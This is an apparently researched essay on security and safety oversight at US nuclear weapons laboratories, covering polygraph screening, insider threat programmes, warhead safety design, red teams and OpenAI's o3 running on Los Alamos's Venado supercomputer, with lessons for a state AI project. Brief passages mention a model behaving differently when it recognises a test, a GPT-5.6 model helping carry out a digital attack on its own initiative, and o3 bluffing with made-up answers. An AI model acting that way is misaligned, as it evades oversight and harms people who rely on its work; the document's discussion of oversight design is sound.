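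The trouble with polygraph screening is mostly that spies are rare. The American Polygraph Association cites studies that put the polygraph's accuracy as high as 98 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*. If the test judged 98 per cent of both spies and loyal staff correctly, then in a workforce of about 10,000 that included 10 spies, it would catch nearly all the spies but also fail about 200 loyal people.

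The test is more useful when there are few suspects and investigators know that one of them did something. At Los Alamos, twenty-six people could enter the NEST vault alone. If one of them took the hard drives, a test with the sensitive threshold would have an 80 per cent chance of catching that person and would wrongly flag about four others, which is few enough for an investigator to follow up. The questions are also clearer, because "Did you take the drives?" has a definite answer, whereas people may honestly disagree about whether they have ever revealed classified information to an unauthorised person.

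The evidence for the polygraph was poor even when the test was used to investigate specific incidents. The Council used 57 studies, mostly of mock crimes in which the participants had little to lose, and concluded that the test did much better than chance but was far from perfect. It warned that people can learn to alter their reactions, and a foreign intelligence service would have good reason to teach them. It also found some evidence that truthful people can react as liars do if they belong to a stigmatised group or if others already believe they are guilty, which is worrying because DOE adopted the test during the Lee affair.

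The Council thought polygraphs had some use, because the prospect of a test may deter spies from applying and prompt people to confess if they believe the test works. But officials who also believe this may relax other precautions. The Council concluded that DOE faced "an unacceptable choice" between accusing too many loyal employees and missing too many spies, and that the test was too inaccurate to rely on for screening.

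### What DOE did with the finding

By then Congress had made the programme much larger than DOE wanted. DOE had tested about 800 people at first. In late 1999 Congress extended the requirement to about 13,000, although Energy Secretary Bill Richardson said that 800 would be enough. Congress added more people the following year, but in 2001 it told DOE to design a new programme that took account of the Council's study.

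In April 2003 Spencer Abraham, who had succeeded Richardson as Energy Secretary, proposed to leave DOE's polygraph rules largely unchanged, citing the war in Iraq and the threat of terrorism. He argued that DOE used a failed test only to start an investigation, a use the Council had allowed. Senator Pete Domenici, whose state includes Los Alamos and Sandia, called the system an affront. Managers at the weapons laboratories worried about morale and recruitment. By September, Abraham's deputy was recommending a smaller programme.

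The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) ended general polygraph screening four years after the Council first released its findings. People in the most sensitive jobs still have a counterintelligence review every five years, mainly of their files. They take a polygraph only if the review turns up worrying foreign ties, if another agency requires one for an assignment, if DOE selects them at random, or if investigators are looking into a specific incident. DOE may not punish anyone or refuse them access solely because of a polygraph result. The Congressional Research Service reported that the change cut the number of people DOE expected to test from over 20,000 to between 2,000 and 2,500.

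Some critics wanted the Department of Energy to give up polygraphs. The department replied, correctly, that Congress had ordered it to have a polygraph programme. Keeping random tests was also consistent with the National Research Council's view that they probably deter people better than scheduled tests. The Code of Federal Regulations still provides for random tests, and the pool includes system administrators of classified computers. Including them is sensible because they can often override the controls that restrain everyone else.

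DOE accepted most of the Council's advice after first trying to avoid it. Congress was partly responsible for the delay, because it had spent two years demanding more tests before the scientific evidence was available.

### A programme to join the layers together

In 2011, after an Army intelligence analyst leaked a large number of classified documents, President Obama ordered federal agencies to set up insider threat programmes. DOE started its own in 2014. The programmes were meant to combine information already held by different offices. A personnel manager might know that an employee was angry about a missed promotion, while a security officer knew that the same person had been copying files late at night. Someone who saw both facts might ask questions, even though neither would justify much alone.

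Nine years later, GAO found that the programme still did not meet seven of the government's 26 minimum standards.

| Standard | What was missing in 2023 |
|---|---|
| Train cleared staff every year | DOE's order did not require yearly training |
| Verify that they complete it | Contractors kept separate records, so DOE could not fully check |
| Review compliance with policy and law | DOE had no formal system of independent reviews |
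| Monitor activity on all classified networks | Coverage was incomplete |
| Have procedures for obtaining sensitive records | The order did not contain any |
| Train the programme's own staff in privacy and civil liberties law | Training was informal and varied between sites |
| Report to the energy secretary every year | The latest report covered 2017 |

The gap in monitoring was the most serious. DOE did not know how many stand-alone classified networks it had, so it could not say how much it was failing to monitor. A stand-alone network has no connection to the outside, which protects it from hackers but also makes it easy for headquarters to overlook. Counterintelligence officials wanted about $55 million over five years for equipment and 20 more analysts, to cover all classified and unclassified networks. The programme's main office had a budget of $3 million a year, and DOE had twice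 asked Congress to cut it. (DOE said it wanted to move the money to other security work.)

DOE had also divided the programme between two offices. The senior official in charge worked in the office for environment, health, safety and security, while the centre that analysed reports of possible threats belonged to the intelligence office. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of Energy's Insider Threat Analysis and Referral Center* (2023) found that the senior official could not see the cases the centre referred to other offices for action. He had neither the clearance to enter the intelligence office's rooms nor an account for receiving classified email.

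There was a reasonable argument for keeping him out, because counterintelligence officers wanted to prevent leaks, and a leak was less likely if fewer people knew about a suspect. But the Lee case had already shown how much an investigation can suffer when people who could help aren't told about it.

The centre was also short of information. Each site had a local group, made up mostly of contractor staff, that was supposed to report possible threats. The centre's director told the inspectors that some contractors held back from reporting because they feared losing their contracts. Award fees discourage honest reporting in the same way.

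In 2017, the latest year for which GAO could find figures, DOE recorded about 250 insider incidents and considered about 100 serious. Most were accidents, such as sending classified information over an unclassified system or leaving a secure area unattended. A few were deliberate, including a case in which someone took nearly $500,000 in bribes and went to prison for 18 months. Since over 100,000 people worked for the department and its contractors, 250 incidents seems low. Given what the inspectors heard about contractors, some sites were probably not reporting everything.

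DOE had asked outsiders for help and then largely ignored their advice. It paid NASA's program evaluators about $1.3 million for an assessment in 2015 and signed a second agreement, worth about $1.7 million, for advice until 2025. By September 2021, 16 of the 18 problems NASA had found in 2015 remained. The evaluators stopped work the next month because DOE was not giving them documents or acting on their advice, and NASA ended the agreement early in 2022. DOE officials had told the evaluators that the programme needed no more documentation because its staff already knew what to do, and that writing things down might make them more accountable.

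### What has changed since the audit

DOE agreed with all seven of GAO's recommendations, and by the spring of 2026 GAO counted five as complete. Most of the progress came from a December 2024 order, which moved the analysis centre into the insider threat programme and made it report to the senior official. The order also replaced the local groups' four vague duties with 14 specific ones and set out what contractors had to report. DOE had already resumed its annual reports.

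Two recommendations were unfinished. DOE was still working on a system to track outside reviewers' advice, and GAO was waiting to see whether the programme would get the money and staff it needed. Both may be harder to carry out than rewriting the order. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025) reported that the department had lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees that year, mainly through resignation schemes and retirements.

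GAO had criticized the wording of the old order, so it was reasonable to close several of the recommendations once the wording was corrected, but that does not show that contractors are now reporting more. GAO also does not say in its update whether DOE has found and monitored all its classified networks. Y-12 had a daily list of broken cameras before the break-in, so a clear written requirement does not guarantee that anyone will act on it.

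### Scientists who leave and visitors who cannot come

A government that wants a laboratory's knowledge can also hire its scientists. China's Thousand Talents programme, which began in 2008, offered researchers abroad good salaries and well-funded laboratories. *The Los Alamos Club* (2022), a report by the private intelligence company Strider Technologies, counts 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021. Fifteen of them had been permanent staff, and at least one had held a Q clearance. Most of this was probably legal, since scientists can take a great deal of unclassified know-how to a new job without breaking the law.

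Involvement in a foreign government's recruitment programme becomes a crime when people hide it. In 2020 Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos scientist, admitted lying to a counterintelligence officer about his involvement with China's Thousand Talents programme. A judge gave him five years' probation and a $75,000 fine. That year DOE tightened an order that bars its own and its laboratories' employees from such programmes. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *The Department of Energy Did Not Consistently Comply With Department Order 486.1A* (2025) found that the department had not followed the order consistently.

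Congress has since barred the weapons laboratories and factories from admitting citizens of China, Russia, Iran or North Korea to areas closed to the public unless the energy secretary grants a waiver. The ban, part of the defence act for fiscal year 2025, took effect in April 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, who wanted a ban covering all the national laboratories, said that about 40,000 foreign citizens had received access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in fiscal year 2023, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia.

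Supporters can point out that DOE struggles to check so many people individually. DOE officials told the department's Office of Inspector General that they had improved their vetting of foreign visitors, but the inspectors thought the department's research was harder to protect because contractors and universities do much of it. A visitor from China may also have relatives at home whom the government can threaten, and interviewing the visitor can't rule that out.

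The main objection is that the laboratories lose talent under such bans. Most Chinese citizens who earn science doctorates in the United States stay for years afterwards, and a temporary research post at a national laboratory has been one way to begin a career there. If the laboratories turn them away, some will go to companies or universities, but others will return to China, as Thousand Talents paid people to do. The Hamre commission gave a similar warning in 2002, after the restrictions that followed the Lee case.

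A ban based on citizenship would also have missed most of the people in the laboratories' past security cases. Greenglass, Hall, Koval, Seborer and Lee were Americans. Fuchs came with a British team, and Anyamba's contact worked for South Africa, which is not on the ban's list of countries. The ban might still deter a different kind of spy. It is easiest to defend at the weapons sites, where few of the people it excludes could have obtained a clearance anyway. At laboratories that do mostly open science, it would exclude many more useful colleagues and protect fewer secrets.

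The problem shown by the polygraph calculation would affect automated monitoring as well as staff vetting at a state-run AI project. Suppose software guarding the model weights wrongly flags one employee in a thousand each day. A project with 3,000 staff would have three false alarms every working day, or about 750 a year, and might wait years for a real one. Analysts could handle three a day if they could quickly find out what each person was supposed to be doing. Requiring two people to approve any copying of the weights would be simpler, and would protect the weights even from a spy who had passed every test.

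## How warhead safety is researched and checked

Background checks and two-person rules protect a nuclear weapon from the people who handle it, but not from accidents such as a fire on the aircraft carrying it. In the late 1960s, engineers at Sandia, which designs the firing systems of American warheads, realised that they could not predict how these weapons would behave in a fire or a crash. They had worked out a remedy by 1972, but the last of the weapons that worried them stayed on alert until 1990.

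### What a fire can do to a bomb

Most nuclear weapons rely on implosion, so the firing system has to detonate the high explosive around the plutonium core at several points at almost the same time. If a crash sets the explosive off at a single point, the blast should only scatter plutonium. The engineers were more afraid that an accident would send stray current through the firing system and make the weapon explode as designed.

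An accidental nuclear explosion nearly happened in January 1961, when a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A single switch was probably all that prevented a nuclear explosion in one of them, and switches of that type had moved by accident in about thirty other incidents. Bombers also crashed at Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in 1968. The conventional explosives in two bombs at Palomares and four at Thule detonated, scattering plutonium at both places.

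Officials usually put the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion at one in a million. They had little evidence for this and often did not say whether they meant per weapon, per year or for the whole arsenal. If they meant per weapon, an arsenal of 10,000 had about a 1 per cent chance of one. In March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the committee linking the Defense Department with the Atomic Energy Commission, set a clearer standard. The chance of a warhead exploding before launch had to be no more than one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in each accident.

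Sandia set up a nuclear safety department that year. William Stevens, who ran it, wrote the fullest insider account of what followed, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). He took part in many of the arguments he describes and admits that his account is opinionated.

Another Sandia engineer, Stan Spray, led a group that burned, baked and crushed weapon parts to see how they would behave. The group found that a charred circuit board could start to conduct electricity, although designers had assumed that a fire would disable a circuit. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a connection could flow back and restore it.

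### Strong links and weak links

Sandia's remedy was to isolate the parts that fire the detonators. The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), the report of a panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell, describes how the designers put these parts behind a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Power can get in only through two switches, called strong links. One closes when it receives a coded signal from the crew, a pattern that a short circuit or a lightning strike is very unlikely to produce. The other closes when it senses the motion of a real flight, such as the bomb's spin.

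A weak link sits behind the barrier. It is a part the weapon needs in order to explode, such as a capacitor. The designers choose one that breaks permanently at a temperature the strong links can withstand, so a fire should disable the weapon before it destroys those switches.

Engineers were confident that a strong link would fail to isolate the warhead in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two strong links fail independently, the chance that both fail in an accident is one in a million, which is Walske's standard. The two-person rule relies on the same independence between employees. The two strong links respond to very different things, which makes them less likely to fail together.

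Weaver, a Sandia systems engineer, argues that passive features like these let designers claim such levels of safety without a nuclear test and with only limited other testing. The Drell panel was more cautious. It thought nobody could confirm a figure like one in a million for every possible accident, and that engineers should keep looking for and removing the largest remaining risks.

A second improvement reduced the risk that a warhead's explosive would detonate in an accident and scatter plutonium. Conventional high explosive can detonate if it hits something at about 100 miles an hour, while the newer "insensitive" kind has to hit at 1,200 miles an hour or more. However, insensitive explosive contains only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead that uses it has to be bigger and heavier.

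### Fowler's letter

Robert Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in September 1973. He required the new firing system in future designs, and by the end of the year he had concluded that the older bombs on alert aircraft were dangerous. His superior, Vice President Glenn Fowler, agreed. On 1 February 1974, a colleague presented a plan to refit these bombs to Sandia's top managers. Stevens reports that their reactions ranged from indifference to direct opposition. The managers dropped the plan after two other vice presidents argued that a refit would imply Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

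In April, Fowler and Peurifoy took their concerns to General Ernest Graves, who oversaw weapons at the Atomic Energy Commission, but he did nothing. On 15 November, Fowler put them on record in a letter to Graves with the subject line "Safety of Aircraft Delivered Nuclear Weapons Now in Stockpile". Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* reproduces the letter in an appendix. Fowler recommended retiring or refitting seven types of weapon over the next ten years and replacing four more. Until then, he wanted the commission to tell the defence secretary about the risk and recommend keeping these weapons on alert only for missions that were "absolutely required for national security reasons".

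Peurifoy thought the letter caused an uproar in Washington because officials could no longer claim they hadn't been told. The Defense Department replied that the size of the problem was unclear. The Defense Nuclear Agency, which advised the armed services, objected that refits would take money from new weapons. Peurifoy put the cost at about $100,000 a weapon, and budget officials estimated $360 million for the two most common Air Force bombs.

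Commanders also worried about readiness, and they had some reason to distrust safety devices. In the 1960s, Lawrence Livermore had added one to the W-47, a warhead for submarine missiles. The device was so unreliable that the Navy had almost no confidence that the warheads would explode if fired. Livermore spent four years trying to fix it, and the Navy had to replace all the warheads. Sandia's new system was simpler, but officers who remembered the W-47 could reasonably have asked for proof that it was reliable.

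### Fifteen years of briefings

The government responded to Fowler mainly by commissioning studies. Stevens thought most of this was delay, although he considered the technical work in the first big study, in 1975 and 1976, excellent. Sandia used that study to draw up a schedule of refits and retirements. By March 1979 the Defense Department had endorsed the aim, but it accepted only two of the refits, asked for more study of ten other weapons and excluded 17. Only three refit programmes went ahead, though the military dealt with some other weapons by moving them or retiring them early.

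Spray had meanwhile begun showing visitors his burned circuit boards. By 1985, he and his colleagues had given about 245 briefings to 2,200 people, of whom 800 came from outside Sandia. By 1990, the total audience had reached about 5,000. Graves attended one of the first briefings and reacted furiously. Later audiences were mostly more polite, but they rarely had the power or money to change anything.

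The engineers had much more success getting the safety system into new weapons. Peurifoy could refuse to approve a new design without it, and the first bomb to have it entered service in 1977. Adding it to a new weapon required little extra work from the Air Force, but refitting an old one took money from something else the Air Force wanted.

In September 1980, a B-52 loaded with nuclear weapons caught fire at Grand Forks, North Dakota. A strong wind blew the flames away from the weapons. Livermore's director later told senators that, with a different wind, the accident could have been worse than Chernobyl. The bomber's weapons included SRAM-A short-range missiles, whose W69 warhead was on Fowler's list. The Air Force kept loading these missiles onto alert bombers for almost ten years after the fire.

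By 1988 Peurifoy was a vice president himself. That February he invited Troy Wade, the acting head of DOE's weapons programme, to bring senior officials to Sandia for a briefing. Wade did not reply. Sandia's president, Irwin Welber, also wrote to DOE before he left office in 1989. His staff had drafted the letter to the under secretary, but Welber softened the wording and sent it to Wade instead, to stay on good terms with the office he dealt with most. Wade did not answer that letter either.

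In March 1989, Peurifoy asked a group of Sandia's lawyers to examine whether the laboratory had done enough to warn the government. They concluded that it had fully met its formal obligations and had sometimes gone outside the usual channels. They were presumably right, but the bombers were still carrying the missiles at the time.

A month later, Senator John Glenn, who was in New Mexico to campaign for a colleague, spent half a day at Sandia. After hearing Peurifoy's briefing, he asked whether the new energy secretary, James Watkins, knew about the problem. Watkins did not, and Glenn, who was about to travel with him, promised to raise it. Gordon Moe, a consultant who had criticised weapon safety in a study for DOE the year before, then briefed Watkins and the defence secretary, Dick Cheney. More studies followed. The Washington Post published the story in May 1990, and Cheney took the missiles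 off the alert bombers in June.

Stevens credits the result partly to persistence and partly to luck and a leak to the press. The laboratory had official channels for raising concerns, but the officials at the end of them could ignore what they received. DOE's member of a joint safety group had already written a formal minority opinion that the SRAM-A did not meet the standards. Getting officials to listen was even harder because the top weapons job at DOE had no permanent holder for more than three years.

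### What the Drell panel changed

The House Armed Services Committee chose three physicists to review the safety of the whole arsenal. Drell's colleagues on the panel were John Foster, a former director of Livermore, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. Their report came out in December 1990. At the start of that year, only about 52 per cent of American nuclear weapons had the new firing system, and 25 per cent had insensitive explosive. The panel found no technical reason for the delay and wanted every weapon to have the firing system.

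The panel also explained why the existing safety groups had been ineffective. The armed service that used a weapon always chaired the two joint groups that reviewed it, and most members worked for the military. A one-star admiral chaired a newer safety committee, although some members had two stars. The panel called this a "career threatening" conflict of interest.

It wanted every weapon to have a "red team" of experts whose job was to find faults in a design they had not worked on. If a red team could not settle a disagreement with the designers, it could go directly to the secretaries of energy and defence. The directors of the three laboratories could do the same in exceptional cases. In any dispute, a weapon would have to be shown to be safe, and a lack of evidence that it was unsafe would not be enough.

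The hardest case was the W88, a new warhead for the Navy's Trident missile. In 1983 officials had chosen conventional explosive for the warhead to preserve the missile's range. The warheads also sat in a ring around a rocket motor whose propellant could detonate. With insensitive explosive, each missile would have had to carry seven warheads instead of eight, fly perhaps 10 per cent less far, or carry less powerful warheads. The panel asked for an urgent review of whether to redesign the system, but the Navy kept the W88 with conventional explosive, so the warhead's safety depends more on careful handling than the panel would have liked.

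The panel had more success elsewhere. Cheney made the SRAM-A decision permanent that December, and the two departments issued a joint policy on weapon safety in 1991. *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a 1995 assessment by a campaign group, the Los Alamos Study Group, judged that retirements and other changes had resolved most of the panel's concerns. By 2012 every type of warhead in the arsenal met Walske's standard for accidental nuclear explosions. These improvements came largely from the end of the Cold War, which let the military discard thousands of old weapons that it had refused to repair.

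### A second design laboratory

The Drell panel wanted Los Alamos and Livermore to lead the red-team reviews of each other's designs. Livermore began as a competitor to Los Alamos, not as a reviewer of its work. In the early 1950s, the physicist Edward Teller argued for a second laboratory because he thought Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly. The Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, led by Oppenheimer, thought a second laboratory would waste scarce talent. Under pressure from the Air Force and Congress, the commission opened one at Livermore, California, in September 1952. Los Alamos tested the first full-scale hydrogen device two months later without Livermore's help, and Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, fizzled.

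Livermore later designed many successful warheads, and the two laboratories routinely competed to design new ones. They reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Designers who disagreed about whether a warhead would work could explode one under the Nevada desert, a test the National Academies call "the ultimate 'peer review'".

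The United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Sandia can still test its switches and batteries, but Los Alamos and Livermore have to judge the nuclear part of a weapon from old test results, computer simulations and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. This made criticism from other experts much more important.

### The annual letters

President Clinton introduced a yearly assessment of the arsenal in 1995, and Congress required it by law in 2002. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) reports that the 2005 and 2006 cycles each took about 14 months, so each began before the previous one had finished.

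It started with a technical report on each type of weapon, written by staff at Los Alamos or Livermore with their colleagues at Sandia. Every year, technicians take some weapons apart to look for ageing and defects. The staff combine these results with simulations and list the factors the weapon most depends on. For each factor, they estimate the margin, which is how far it is from the point where the weapon would stop working properly, and compare that margin with their uncertainty. A margin of 10 units is comfortable if the uncertainty is 2, but not if it is 9. In a separate review, GAO found in 2006 that the laboratories understood and applied this method differently.

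The other laboratories, NNSA and the military commented on several drafts. A red team at each laboratory, with members from all three laboratories, then challenged the technical work. The laboratory's director considered the comments and the red team's challenges, and wrote a personal report by 1 December saying whether each weapon was still safe and reliable and whether only a nuclear test could settle any remaining doubt. The commander of the nuclear forces wrote a similar report. The secretaries of energy and defence had to send these reports to the president by 1 March, and the president had to forward them to Congress by 15 March.

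| Document | Written by | What others may do |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report on each weapon | Laboratory staff | Other laboratories, NNSA and the military may comment on drafts |
| Red team report | Experts from all three laboratories, some of them retired | The director must include a summary of its findings in the director's own report |
| Director's report | Each laboratory's director | The secretaries must pass it on unaltered |
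| Commander's report | Head of US Strategic Command | The secretaries must pass it on unaltered |
| Summary and covering letter | The Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the two departments | The secretaries sign the letter and give their own conclusions; the president may add comments |

The ban on altering the directors' reports is the most valuable part of this process. In 1989 a warning from Sandia's president could go no further than an acting assistant secretary, but now a director's warning has to reach the White House and Congress. The rule cannot stop directors from softening their own letters, as Welber did. They work for contractors whose fees and contracts depend on NNSA, so they have a reason to stay on good terms with it. NNSA also told staff not to use the technical reports to promote particular upgrades or facilities. This was a sensible way to stop the laboratories from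 using the reports to seek funding, but it might make staff hesitate to say that a weapon needed an upgrade.

The red teams are weaker than the ones Drell's panel wanted. Their members can interview staff without telling managers, and the retired ones have little to lose. But they have no budget and cannot run their own experiments, so they mostly rely on data from the people they are checking. They report to their lab's director and cannot report directly to the secretaries. At Los Alamos, only the director and senior weapons managers saw the red team's findings, while Livermore and Sandia shared theirs more widely.

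GAO's interviewees said they would report an urgent problem without waiting for the annual letters. The letters are more useful for slower problems like the SRAM-A's, which officials could otherwise put off fixing every year. But the process does not require anyone to fix what a director reports.

### Mistakes that everyone shares

In 2015, a National Academies committee found that peer review at the laboratories was generally "healthy and robust". Its complaints were mostly about procedure. Outside the largest reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written rules about when a review was necessary, who should take part or what to do with the findings. Sandia had good rules but brought in fewer outside experts than the rules called for.

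The committee was more worried about the designers. The laboratories had not held a full design competition since nuclear testing ended, and the committee expected everyone with hands-on experience of designing and testing a nuclear weapon to be gone within about ten years. It wanted the laboratories to compete to design and build a prototype that would never enter service, so that younger staff would learn which of their ideas worked outside computer simulations. It also urged Los Alamos and Livermore to keep using different approaches and methods.

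It matters that the two laboratories use different methods, for the same reason that the two strong links respond to different signals. If both laboratories rely on the same wrong assumption, the second review adds almost nothing.

The weapons programme has made mistakes of this kind. Until the late 1980s, computers could simulate an accidental detonation only in two dimensions. When faster machines made three-dimensional calculations possible, the older results turned out inadequate and sometimes misleading. The House Armed Services Committee's panel reported that some warheads in the arsenal were more likely to explode by accident than anyone had believed. A rival laboratory with the same kind of computer would probably have made the same error. Nobody had questioned the belief that fire would disable a circuit until Spray's group tested it by burning circuits.

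The end of nuclear testing makes shared mistakes harder to discover. Both laboratories check their simulations against the same archive of past tests, and a red team drawn from three laboratories will mostly contain people with similar training. GAO found that the two laboratories calculated margins differently, which made their results harder to compare but may also have made it less likely that both would be wrong in the same way.

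### What rivalry costs and what it catches

The clearest documented case of one laboratory catching another's error comes from an unfriendly contest between Livermore and Sandia's California branch. In the mid-1970s, the two were designing a bomb called the B77, which became extremely expensive. Livermore blamed Sandia's new firing system and began to design its own safety devices. The first depended on an electronic logic circuit. According to Stevens, reviewers saw that a single event could bypass it, so it lacked the independence that made Sandia's system safe. Livermore moved on to a mechanical lock, which by 1978 was turning into a device that needed a unique signal, much like Sandia's. In 1980, Livermore made a version of it the first choice for the warhead of a new cruise missile.

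Review improved the design here, and the rivals adopted some of Sandia's principles. But the contest was also wasteful and rather petty. Someone sent one of Livermore's reports to a Sandia vice president in a blank envelope. Later reviews attributed the B77's cost to its many new technologies, and the government cancelled the bomb in December 1977. Stevens worked for one of the competitors, so Livermore's engineers might tell the story differently.

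Rival laboratories can also cooperate when they find something serious. In June 1975, Los Alamos and Livermore jointly told the government that new calculations showed "there may be a problem" with a hazard they had analysed before. Their letter led to a two-year study of how the military stored its warheads. Stevens compares the letter to whistleblowing, because critics could have used it as evidence that the laboratories had made an earlier mistake.

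The competition to design the Reliable Replacement Warhead shows how such contests can go wrong. In the mid-2000s, NNSA asked both laboratories to design a warhead that would be easier to make and maintain without nuclear tests. Both produced innovative designs, but the teams' experts could not criticise each other's ideas or answer criticism before the designs went to NNSA and the military. The National Academies found that this reduced the value of the exercise and left "deep resentments". Livermore won, and *FY2007 LLNL PER*, its federal performance review, praised the victory, but Congress then declined to fund the warhead.

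Keeping a second laboratory with thousands of staff to check the first one's work is expensive. Much of the evidence that would justify the cost is classified, and public examples are fairly few. The Drell panel nevertheless considered it extremely important to keep two independent design teams, because the calculations were so complicated and relied on such rough approximations. That argument became stronger after 1992, when the laboratories could no longer settle disagreements with a nuclear test. Rivalry between the laboratories does less harm if their reviewers see each other's work before either laboratory has a contract at stake.

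Safety engineers at Sandia worked for the organisation whose products they criticised, as alignment researchers would in a state-run AI project. The project should let these researchers run their own experiments, as Spray's group could and the later red teams could not. It should also let them send warnings that officials must pass on unaltered and answer by a fixed date. Proposals for AI safety cases, in which developers have to argue that a system is safe, put the burden of proof where Drell's panel wanted it. A second team would be most useful if it tested the models with different methods and data. Unlike a warhead designer, it could run the actual system as often as it liked, although a model that recognised a test might behave differently in use.

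## OpenAI's model weights on a classified Los Alamos computer

In 2025 the three laboratories that check each other's warheads began sharing OpenAI's o3 model. OpenAI installed it on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, and the laboratory put Venado on a classified network. This is the first well-documented case of a company's frontier model running on a weapons laboratory's own classified computer, although many details are secret.

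### The delivery

OpenAI announced the agreement on 30 January 2025 at a meeting in Washington with members of Congress and representatives of the new Trump administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*. The company would work with Microsoft to install o1 or another model from the same series of "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the same day that it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with Livermore and Sandia.

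The fullest account of what followed is Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting the laboratory in January 2026. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing o3's weights. The official announcements don't mention the briefcases, so Keating presumably heard about them from people he met at the laboratory.

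Carrying the weights in by briefcase is sensible because a few terabytes fit on a handful of drives, and hand delivery avoids connecting the computer to an outside network. Los Alamos had spent years removing portable drives because staff kept losing track of them, but one delivery under guard is much easier to supervise than 80,000 disks in daily use. It is not public whether OpenAI encrypted the drives or what happened to them afterwards.

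The accounts are less clear about the next three months. According to Vox, scientists first used the model for general research, and the laboratory moved Venado to the secure network in August. On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said only that the move had happened "earlier this year" and that o3 was now running. If Vox has the order right, the weights arrived under armed guard and were then kept through early summer on a computer that was not yet on the classified network. This was not necessarily careless, because Vox describes the laboratory's machines as closed to the wider internet.

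### Who controls the model

Researchers at all three laboratories type questions to the model from their desktop computers, as they would with a chatbot. The 2025 announcements omitted most other details a security officer would want.

| Subject | What the announcements explained | What they left out |
|---|---|---|
| Users | Researchers at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia | How many, and who approves them |
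| Weights | OpenAI supplied them | Who owns the copy on Venado, and which staff can read it |
| Updates | The deal allowed for different o-series models | Who decides on a new version and brings it in |
| Permitted work | OpenAI would review nuclear security uses selectively | Whether it has refused any |
| Logs | Nothing | Who reads them, and how long the laboratory keeps them |
| Results | Broad subjects, such as the ageing of plutonium | Any finding from weapons work |

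The contract is not public, but OpenAI presumably still owns the weights, because it usually licenses its models rather than selling them. The logs probably stay at Los Alamos, because a question that contains weapon secrets is itself secret, and OpenAI could not take a record of it back to an ordinary office. If so, OpenAI could not monitor for misuse in its usual way, and the laboratory would have to do it.

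OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "careful and selective review" of nuclear security uses, and advice on AI safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. This gives a private company some say over what a weapons laboratory does with its own computer. It is hard to tell how much, because neither side has described a disagreement. The extent matters because a laboratory that relies on a company's model could end up in a feud like the one Vox mentions between the Pentagon and Anthropic, another supplier, in early 2026.

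Scientists adopted the model quickly. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox he was "surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Mike Lang, the director of the laboratory's AI office, hoped AI could help design an explosive that would not go off if dropped. This would continue the work on insensitive explosives that the Drell panel had urged.

But o3 also made things up. One reader, replying to a post about the Vox article in the LessWrong thread *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, was less worried about the model taking over than about its "catastrophic willingness to bluff", and hoped the laboratories used it only for work they could check. Made-up answers are a particular concern for the laboratories because they review each other's weapons. If designers at one laboratory and reviewers at the other ask the same model the same question, they may well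 get the same wrong answer.

### Other models and the Genesis Mission

The laboratories also use AI in several other ways, most of which involve less secret work than Venado does. Sandia Lab News reports that Sandia set up its own version of ChatGPT in Microsoft's cloud in May 2024 so that staff could ask about sensitive but unclassified matters. Livermore offered Anthropic's Claude to its roughly 10,000 staff in July 2025.

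These cloud services are easy to update. OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models to government users in August 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*), a few weeks after one of the models had helped carry out a digital attack on its own initiative. The service had a security authorisation called FedRAMP, which covers how well a cloud service protects its customers' data but does not test how the model behaves.

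Venado cannot download a new model, so somebody has to bring one in and the laboratory has to approve it. In 2026, a year into the partnership, Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that the three laboratories were using the models more. It also plans two more AI supercomputers, Mission and Vision. Moving Venado had cut off several unclassified projects, and the new machines would let weapons research and more open science proceed separately. Vox reported that the laboratory expected both machines in the summer of 2026, but in July NNSA (2026) still described them as planned.

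The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is much broader. The Department of Energy (DOE) wants to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI in "a single integrated system" (DOE, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024, a web page since updated). By October 2026 the mission had 297 projects (DOE, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion and nuclear fuel (Horwath, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*, 2026).

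Vox put the mission's initial funding at $320 million, while Horwath described it as a $5 billion programme by July. According to Zhang, the mission's head, Darío Gil, has rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to it.

Seven of the 26 challenges that DOE set concern nuclear weapons and national security, according to Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*. In one, AI would search decades of test records, some handwritten. In others, it would help analysts trace radioactive material to its source, or speed up the handover of new weapons from designers to factories.

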